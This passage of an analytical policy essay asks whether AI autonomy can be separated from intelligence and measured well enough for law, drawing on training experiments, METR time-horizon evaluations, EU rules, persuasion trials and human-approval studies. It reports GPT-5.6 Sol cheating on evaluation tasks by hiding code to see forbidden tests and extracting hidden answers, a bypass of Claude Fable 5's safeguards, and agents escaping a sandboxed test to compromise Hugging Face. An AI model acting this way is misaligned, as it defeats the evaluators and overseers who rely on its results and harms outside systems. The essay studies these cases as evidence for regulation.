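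The correlation also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI's analyses cover general-purpose models that companies decided to build, so they leave out systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures well but can't do tasks such as booking a flight. Including more such systems would weaken the correlation. But AlphaFold lacks generality as well as autonomy, and Aguirre also needs models that are intelligent, general and hard to make autonomous. Correlations can't show how much work it would take to turn such a model into an agent. To find out, researchers have to change a model and measure the effect.

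### Seventy-eight examples

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made GLM-4.5, a general model, a much better agent by fine-tuning it on only 78 examples. The model has 355 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. Each example was a complete record of a software development or research task. Four doctoral students did the tasks with GPT-5, which could use tools through a command-line program, and kept trying until each task succeeded. The records contained GPT-5's reasoning, its tool calls and the results, and averaged about 42,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

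GLM-4.5's average score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%, and a smaller version's score rose from 17.0% to 34.3%. More data did not necessarily help. GLM-4.5 reached only 47.8% when Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples from another dataset.

The training seems to have improved how the model works as an agent more than what it knows. Without the command-line tools, its average score on coding, science and customer-service tests rose only slightly, from 48.7% to 50.0%. This fits earlier research, quoted in a later study of training data, which found that fine-tuning usually adds only a little to the abilities a model already has.

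A small company could afford four students and 78 records, so this kind of training would probably count as "easy" under Aguirre's test. But the result is less alarming because the experiment improved an existing agent instead of converting a passive model. GLM-4.5 already scored 45.1% before the extra training. The examples also depended on GPT-5, an agent that another company had already built.

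The training jobs may also have resembled the AgencyBench tasks. One example job in the paper is to build the board game Gomoku in five stages, and one of the ten AgencyBench tasks is to build a Gomoku game. On the other tests, with the tools available, the average score rose only from about 42% to 46%.

### Leaving something out of the training data

Another experiment removed an ability instead of adding one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on text without most of the documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the main dataset. A gentler version used a small classifier late in training to put harmless biology text back in. All the models trained on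 the same total amount of text.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a demanding test of knowledge related to biological threats, in which they couldn't compare the possible answers. Their scores in unrelated subjects, common sense and reading did not noticeably drop. A developer can therefore deliberately leave at least some kinds of knowledge out of an otherwise general model.

The gap was also hard to fill. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Several hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after the main training. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good enough material for such an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Aguirre needs this kind of obstacle, which makes a missing ability expensive to restore.

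It is less clear that filtering would work for planning. Knowledge about dangerous viruses comes from a small share of documents, but plans appear in recipes, repair manuals, novels and computer code. Filtering out all such text might make a general model much less useful.

The filtered models also answered correctly when the relevant passage was in their input. Similarly, someone could write a plan and give it to a myopic model one step at a time. The model would still be unable to plan, but the whole system might not need it to.

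Aguirre's reluctant oracle has a different weakness. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to produce toxic text or attempt harmful requests. They suspect that filtering works poorly for propensities because a model doesn't need precise facts to have them. Reluctance to answer questions about action is a propensity. If a developer had to add it after the main training, someone with a copy of the model could probably remove it with little effort. The myopic model therefore looks like the more promising remedy.

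All of this extrapolates from small models that O'Brien and colleagues tested mainly with multiple-choice questions. They did not train the models as chatbots or agents. Their results show that selective ignorance is possible, but building a weak planner might require a very different training method.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. The levels differ only in how much the agent may do alone, so its autonomy can change while the agent stays the same. Even a mediocre agent can run by itself if its tasks are simple and well defined. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents that organisations build for their own use, has adopted the five levels and applies stricter controls at the higher ones.

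This makes a good case that granted autonomy is separate from intelligence. But Aguirre's footnote is about autonomous capability, and Feng and colleagues' own method for measuring autonomy also depends on capability. In their proposed "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it gets the highest level of autonomy. Otherwise, the evaluators increase the user's involvement each round until the agent succeeds, and rate it by how much help it needed.

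Suppose the threshold is 80% and each task is a booking with 20 steps. Two AI travel agents have the same permissions, and neither has to wait for approval. One succeeds at 97% of steps and the other at 99.5%, so they complete about 54% and 90% of bookings, as in Aguirre's 20-step example. The first falls below the threshold and needs a user's help, while the second gets the highest autonomy level. Their ratings differ only because the second makes fewer mistakes. Design also affects the rating, since an agent that had to wait for approval would get stuck in the first round. The method therefore measures a mixture of what the developer allows and what the agent can do.

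Feng and colleagues also recognise that a formal difference in autonomy may not matter much. They say an agent that can generate revenue after one simple approval from its user poses similar risks to one that does it alone. Their argument therefore supports rules about how companies deploy agents more than it supports treating a highly capable model as safely passive.

### An experiment that would decide it

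Researchers could test whether autonomy is separable from general intelligence by combining the methods of O'Brien and Xiao. They would train three models from scratch with the same architecture and amount of computation. An ordinary model would learn from the full dataset. A passive model would learn from a version without the records of tool use, agent transcripts and detailed plans that filters could find. A control model would learn from a version with the same amount of text removed at random, to show how much of any difference came from having less varied data.

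The researchers would first test all three models without tools in subjects such as science, mathematics and law. Then they would give each model the same scaffold and train separate copies on 78, 1,000 and 10,000 examples of agents at work, keeping one copy of each without this training. They would then measure how well each copy completed long tasks unlike those in the examples. They would have to run each task many times to see where the failures occurred.

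If the passive model matched the control in every subject but was still a poor agent after 10,000 examples, developers could separate the properties by design, and Aguirre's smart general oracles would be realistic. If it caught up as an agent after only 78 examples, anyone able to train it could easily end its passivity. If it instead fell behind in science and mathematics, that would suggest that learning to plan is part of becoming intelligent, which would fit Branwen's view that systems learn better when they can act.

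The models would have to be large, because one with 6.9 billion parameters may be too weak to complete long tasks even with ordinary training, and the experiment would then find no difference to explain. The researchers would also need to repeat it at several sizes, because a more capable model might work out how to plan from its other knowledge. This would be expensive, and even a successful result would not be conclusive. O'Brien and colleagues say of their own tests that a failed attack gives only a lower bound on what a better one could achieve.

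Companies that want regulators to treat a highly capable general model as a tool have the best reason to pay for the experiment. Based on the existing evidence, regulators have little reason to assume that such a model would be hard to convert into an agent.

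## Can the three properties be measured well enough for law?

Regulators would have to test a model before treating it as passive, and the test would have to be precise enough to hold up if a company challenged the result in court.

### From human working time to a score

METR's time horizon is the measurement closest to Aguirre's autonomy test. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that an AI agent completes in 50% of attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced it in 2025 and put the horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at around 110 minutes. METR gives each model a scaffold and tools, so the result reflects what the model can do autonomously, regardless of the permissions the developer grants in its own products.

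METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where there are no reliable times, METR uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

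Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent's chance of success is one half. If *h* were 4 hours and β were 1, the agent would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. If β were 0.5, the horizon would still be 4 hours, but the agent would complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks.

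The choice of curve matters because there are few long tasks to constrain it. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that reasonable alternative curves would cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The uncertainty is large even without the choice of curve. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If a statute set its threshold at 16 hours, the longest horizon METR considers reliable, the model could be above or below it.

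### Competence and independence in one number

A time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can complete. METR says explicitly that it is not the length of time an agent can act by itself. The score depends on both independence, since the agent works without human help, and knowledge. An agent that loses track of its plan and an agent that doesn't know enough cryptography can fail the same task and get the same score. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), adds that the suite has no tasks in which an agent exchanges messages with a person, so it can't show how much help either agent would have needed.

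Self-driving cars and trading bots are among Aguirre's examples of strong autonomy, but they cannot attempt these tasks and so have no time horizon on them. A language model's horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. According to METR, horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. A regulator would therefore have to decide which kinds of work to measure.

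The 50% point also has no special legal significance. A much lower success rate could matter for safety, since an agent that can break into a bank's computers in only 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. For an AI travel agent with a credit card, the relevant rate is much higher, but very high reliability is difficult to measure. A METR researcher estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

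### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or 270 hours

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

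METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted those attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it discarded them, several of the most informative long tasks had no data left, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Suppose an agent attempts ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the evaluators discard the tasks on which it cheated. The scoring rule alone therefore determines whether the fitted curve crosses 50% before or after tasks of this length.

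METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but a company could easily dispute it in court if the law relied on the time horizon.

How a test should score cheating depends on what the law is for. An employer gains nothing from a program that passes its tests only because the agent found the answers, so a measure of usefulness should count the attempt as a failure. A regulator who wants to know whether people could contain the agent should be more worried by the cheating, because getting around the limits of a test is a complex action that nobody authorised. A legal test should therefore report cheating separately instead of counting it as a success or failure. It should also fix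 the instructions in advance, since METR believes their exact wording affects how often models cheat.

Lassiter and Bent report that AI agents often exploit shortcuts to improve their benchmark scores and that evaluations rarely detect or penalise this.

### What agents do at work

Companies' usage records cover real tasks instead of artificial ones, but they don't measure autonomous capability directly either. The median Claude Code run in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds. A regulator who relied on that figure would conclude that Claude Code was hardly autonomous, although most of the short runs may have been small requests. A developer could also shorten the recorded runs by adding approval prompts, without changing the model.

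Success on real tasks is more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents completed internal research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the October rates, with each placed at the midpoint of its time range, would cross 50% at a little over two hours, compared with under one hour for the March rates.

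This is far below the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. The comparison supports him on the length of the horizon, though it involves different models and relies on OpenAI's own estimates of task length and success. By the same crude calculation, the horizon at work more than doubled in seven months, so it also seems to be growing quickly.

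One difference is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work often depends on earlier conversations or an unfamiliar body of code. Another is that "research" covers very different jobs. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The company's overall average includes both kinds of task, so an agent that looks moderately autonomous could need no help with one job and constant help with another.

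### One average for ten abilities

Measures of generality have a similar problem with averages. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their test on a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from decades of test results.

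The test covers ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each contributes up to 10% to the total. This breakdown is much more precise than Aguirre's "wide scope of application". The ten separate scores also show which abilities a system lacks. These invented scores illustrate why the total alone is not enough to show this.

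| System | Scores out of 100 | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 for every ability | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 for nine abilities, 0 for storing memories | 90 | 0 |
| C | 100 for nine abilities, 0 for hearing | 90 | 0 |

System B would struggle to run a six-month project because it could not remember the previous day's work, while system C would only need its instructions in writing. Yet all three systems get the same average score for generality. Using the lowest score instead would separate A from the others, but it would count C's inability to hear as heavily as B's lack of memory.

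A developer could also exploit either rule. Suppose the law counted a system as strongly general if its average was at least 90. A developer whose system scored 95 on every ability could remove its hearing and reduce the average to 85.5. A customer could then restore most of the lost function with an ordinary speech-recognition program. Regulators would need to consider the whole profile and how easily somebody could fill each gap.

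The test doesn't measure generality separately from intelligence, because a system earns points only by performing well. Aguirre's definition also includes the ability to learn new tasks, which a fixed set of questions can't fully test. If a developer had trained its model on very similar questions, the model would look more adaptable than it is.

### Which expert?

Aguirre's test for intelligence compares AI with human experts, so its result depends on which experts the evaluators choose. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are skilled, but they don't know the project beforehand, so METR likens them to new employees or freelance contractors. According to METR's notes on limitations, top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster. Witkin argues in *Against the METR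 graph* that the sample is far too small and biased.

Whether an AI agent is faster than a human expert depends on which expert it is compared with. Suppose a program's regular programmer could repair it in one hour, a new contractor would take eight, and an AI agent takes four. The contractor is the better standard for judging whether the agent could work in an unfamiliar company, and the regular programmer is the better standard for judging whether it could replace the company's own staff.

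The choice of task matters just as much. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on AI research abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system could therefore program as well as experts but be much worse than them at deciding which programs are worth writing.

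Test conditions can change the result even when the expert and the task stay the same. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 30% of attempts, while experts solve 70% with one attempt each. If the model gets five independent attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer, its success rate rises to 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The model is below expert level with one attempt and above it with five. Five attempts may be a fair test when answers are easy to check, as with a mathematical proof, but not when each attempt is an operation on a patient.

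Test results also depend on how the work is scored. Automatic tests can accept a program that works but that nobody could maintain. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

### What a better scaffold can reveal

A test shows what a system did under particular conditions, not the most it could do. Finding the conditions that bring out its best performance is called elicitation. Before a full evaluation, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold, and fixes problems that cause spurious failures. Afterwards, it checks that the model had enough tokens to finish.

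A model's scaffold can have a large effect on its score. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar puzzles. With a scaffold specialised for OpenAI's model, it scored 99.9%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The lower score is fairer for comparing companies because every model uses the same scaffold, but the higher score is more relevant to a law based on what somebody could make a model do.

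A good score is strong evidence of ability if the model didn't cheat, but a poor score might only mean that the evaluators chose the wrong tools or gave up too early, or that the model did less than it could. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and a model that recognises a test might behave differently.

### The passive safe harbour

Elicitation is especially important for the safe harbour that Aguirre offers to passive systems. Their limits must hold "even under modest modification", but Aguirre doesn't specify who makes the modification, how much effort counts as modest, or how limited the modified system must be.

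The answer may depend entirely on these details. The table shows invented results for one general model on tasks that take a person two hours.

| Who modifies the model | Permitted effort | Tasks the model then completes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 0% |
| A hobby programmer | A weekend connecting it to tools | 4% |
| A small company | $50,000 of further training | 35% |
| A government laboratory | $10 million and full access to the model | 80% |

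The model would probably be passive by the hobby programmer's standard but not by the small company's. Lawmakers could base the standard on how the developer releases the model. If anyone can download it, the small company's budget is a reasonable minimum, because many people can afford that much. If customers can only send it questions through the developer's website, they can connect tools to it but can't retrain it. In that case, the developer would also have to show that nobody is likely to steal the model.

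The case of OpenClaw suggests that turning a language model into an agent may take little effort. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) traces its history. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend side project. It connected a language model to his computer, so that he could send an instruction from his phone and the model could run commands and change files. *ASTELD* rates a later version at up to the fourth of five levels of autonomy, at which an agent plans and carries out complex goals from start to finish.

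OpenClaw shows that the effort needed to turn a model into an agent can fall after release. Once Steinberger had published the software, people with no programming experience could install it. A safety case that correctly assumed a month of expert work could be out of date as soon as somebody shared the result online. OpenClaw doesn't show that a weekend would be enough to convert a model whose developer had deliberately kept it passive, because Steinberger was an experienced software entrepreneur and the model he used, Claude, was already good at using tools.

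A developer couldn't rely on the existing retraining experiments to claim the safe harbour. Xiao and colleagues improved a model that was already an agent, and O'Brien and colleagues left out biological knowledge rather than planning ability. The developer would have to hire people to attempt the conversion and report how much it cost.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a related dispute between the US government and Anthropic in June 2026, over a safeguard rather than passivity. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with filters that sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, the government suspended access by foreign nationals, citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. A law that relied on "modest modification"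 would produce similar disputes unless it specified in advance how much effort counts as modest.

### Definitions in European law

The EU AI Act avoids measuring autonomy by requiring very little of it. Recital 12 describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. This description combines granted autonomy with autonomous capability. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude only systems designed to work with full manual human involvement. A chatbot and a coding agent both meet this requirement, so nobody has to determine how autonomous either is.

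Many of the Act's stricter duties depend instead on how a system is used. The Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A screening system needs one whether it rejects applicants by itself or only ranks them for a manager. This use-based approach is easier to apply than Aguirre's test, but it leaves most of his concern about very capable models to other parts of the Act.

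Generality has a more concrete threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. These criteria are only indicative. For example, a model above the compute threshold that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

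The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which gives its developer further duties. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The criteria for designation include the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use. The Act therefore selects most models by compute and lets officials consider autonomy and generality in the remaining cases, without requiring a score for either.

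### Compute as a trigger

Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training. For most language models, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6*ND*

where C is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A developer that plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens can calculate that it will need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It would know before it started that the model would exceed the European threshold, whereas nobody can test a model's autonomy or intelligence until the model exists.

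A measure of training compute can miss large improvements in how well a model works as an agent. Xiao and colleagues made a 355-billion-parameter model a much better agent by training it on 78 examples, which contained about 3.3 million tokens. By the same formula, one pass through the examples would take at most about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of 10^25. Adding a scaffold requires no training compute.

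The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models have the same weakness. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This protects small companies from duties they couldn't meet, but training that uses little compute to turn a passive model into an agent would fall far below the threshold.

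Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which models to test than for judging how autonomous they are. A regulator could require every general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to be tested for autonomous capability, and use the results to set legal duties. This threshold would still miss a dangerous small model, so the regulator would also need the power to test models below it when there was evidence of unusual ability.

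### What a workable test would need

Evaluators could separate autonomy from competence by running each task both with a technician who carries out the model's instructions and reports what happened, and with the model working alone through a scaffold. A model that completes 80% of the tasks with the technician and 8% alone is competent but passive, at least with that scaffold. One that completes 20% with the technician and 18% alone is independent but not very competent. A score based only on the solo runs would make both models look weak. Evaluators would also have to test the technician without the model, in case she was solving the tasks herself.

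The law would have to be equally specific about the kinds of task, the experts used for comparison, the number of attempts, and the people and budget available for modifying the model. The tasks would have to be secret so that developers couldn't train on them, and some would have to be much longer than those used now. For the passive safe harbour, the evaluators would need permission to retrain the model if future users could do so.

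A statute would also have to say how to treat uncertainty. Since a safe harbour benefits the developer, it would be reasonable to require the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.6, with an upper limit of 66 hours, would fail this test at any threshold within the range that METR's current tasks can measure reliably. The rule would sometimes deny the safe harbour to the developer of a model that was in fact below the threshold, but it would give developers a reason to pay for more precise tests.

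Evaluators would need more time and independence than they have now. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release and tested it on five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR noted that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help its competitors. OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR warned readers not to treat that evaluation as formal oversight. These arrangements are useful for voluntary research, but a regulator would need a legal right to the evidence and a way to show it to a court in confidence.

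Even with these changes, a claim of passivity would be easier to disprove than to confirm. Finding one cheap way to turn a model into an agent would show that it does not qualify, but a hundred failed attempts might only mean that nobody had found the right method. A regulator could allow for this by granting the safe harbour for a year at a time and withdrawing it if somebody published a cheap method. Withdrawal would work for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

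## Does keeping autonomy low keep people in control?

Even a model that can do nothing except answer questions affects the world through the people who read its answers. It could change their minds or help them do something harmful, and they could hand their decisions over to it by approving whatever it proposes. How much low autonomy protects people therefore depends partly on how they respond to what a system tells them.

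### Persuasion through text alone

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether AI systems are better than skilled people at changing opinions. The experiments covered 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI system, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. After the conversation, participants rated the same position again.

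The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debating champions. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the policy positions and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control.

| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
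| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | – | About 13 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. The coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting the position, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

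The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up.

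This is a problem for the argument that a passive system leaves decisions to its user. The user still decides, but relies on claims that the system selected and supplied faster than anyone could check them. The experiment also suggests a remedy unrelated to autonomy, which is to limit the length and speed of replies. Few people would want that limit on a chatbot that summarises contracts, but a law could impose it on political campaigns.

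In the fourth experiment, participants talked to the model Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Text can therefore change what people do as well as what they say they believe, at least when little money is at stake.

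Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The shift produced by human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation is therefore unlikely to decide many votes a year later. A chatbot that someone consults every day has many more opportunities to persuade them, but the researchers have not tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

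The researchers told the AI what to argue for, so the experiments show what a campaign or an advertiser could do with a passive system. They don't show an AI persuading people for its own purposes, although a system that had such purposes could use the same skill. Aguirre calls personalised persuasion "a significant threat" even from AI that stays within his limits. In Keep the Future Human, he suggests rules on privacy and manipulation, and AI assistants with a duty to put their users' interests before the provider's.

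A system with low autonomy can still reach many people, even though it waits for somebody to start a conversation. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and a campaign can use ordinary software to send the first message.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A passive system could also give dangerous advice to someone who wants it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such advice helps in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

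The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials to use.

Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group was more successful at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with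 a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because far fewer people completed the core tasks than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had assumed completion rates of about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, and a trial of this size would have detected that difference only about 36% of the time. The null result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no useful help.

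The trial also provides little evidence about later models or more experienced users. In one of the core tasks, the models often made mistakes that a newer model might avoid, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A trained biologist would be more likely to notice a wrong answer and ask a better question. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials, so a novice working alone would face obstacles that the trial left out.

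Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. This somewhat supports keeping AI passive, because the usefulness of an AI that only gives advice depends on what its user can do by hand. An AI system that controlled laboratory robots would rely less on the user's skill. Keeping AI passive protects less against harms that need no physical skill, such as email fraud.

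### Approval without scrutiny

Aguirre wants people to make the key decisions, but a person can have the final say without adding much judgement. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how a passive system is supposed to work.

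On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own.

One study in the analysis found both patterns with the same experimental design. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average across the analysis. This is discouraging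 for Karnofsky's idea that a tool could show its reasoning and let the user judge.

If the same pattern holds for newer systems, human judgement will add least where AI is strongest. But average accuracy doesn't measure control, since a doctor who sometimes wrongly overrules an AI might also prevent a rare disaster that hardly affects the average. Most of the experiments also asked people to choose between fixed options, and combinations of people and AI did significantly better when people had to create something, such as a text or an image.

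More recent evidence comes from coding agents that ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

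Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. An automatic check, which uses a separate AI classifier to review each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the automatic check missed, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the total only to 943.

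The testers weren't working on their own code and may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. Still, repetition seems to have caused the fall from 17% to 5%, and real users face long series of requests too.

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. A user who approves every request from an agent without checking it can still intervene but has largely stopped sensing. On Feng and colleagues' scale, this user is still an approver, even though the agent acts almost alone in practice.

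People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users probably reject some plans because of preference rather than danger, but they do appear to read them. This fits Aguirre's emphasis on key decisions better than it fits a rule that a person must approve every step.

Anthropic has moved away from having people approve every step. In August 2026 it made the automatic check the default in Claude Code for most subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

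### When agents exceed their permissions

The clearest evidence for keeping autonomy low comes from the security incidents of 2026, which involved agents with tools. In July, about 1,200 agents were running in an internal OpenAI test that was supposed to isolate them from one another. They left the test environment, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

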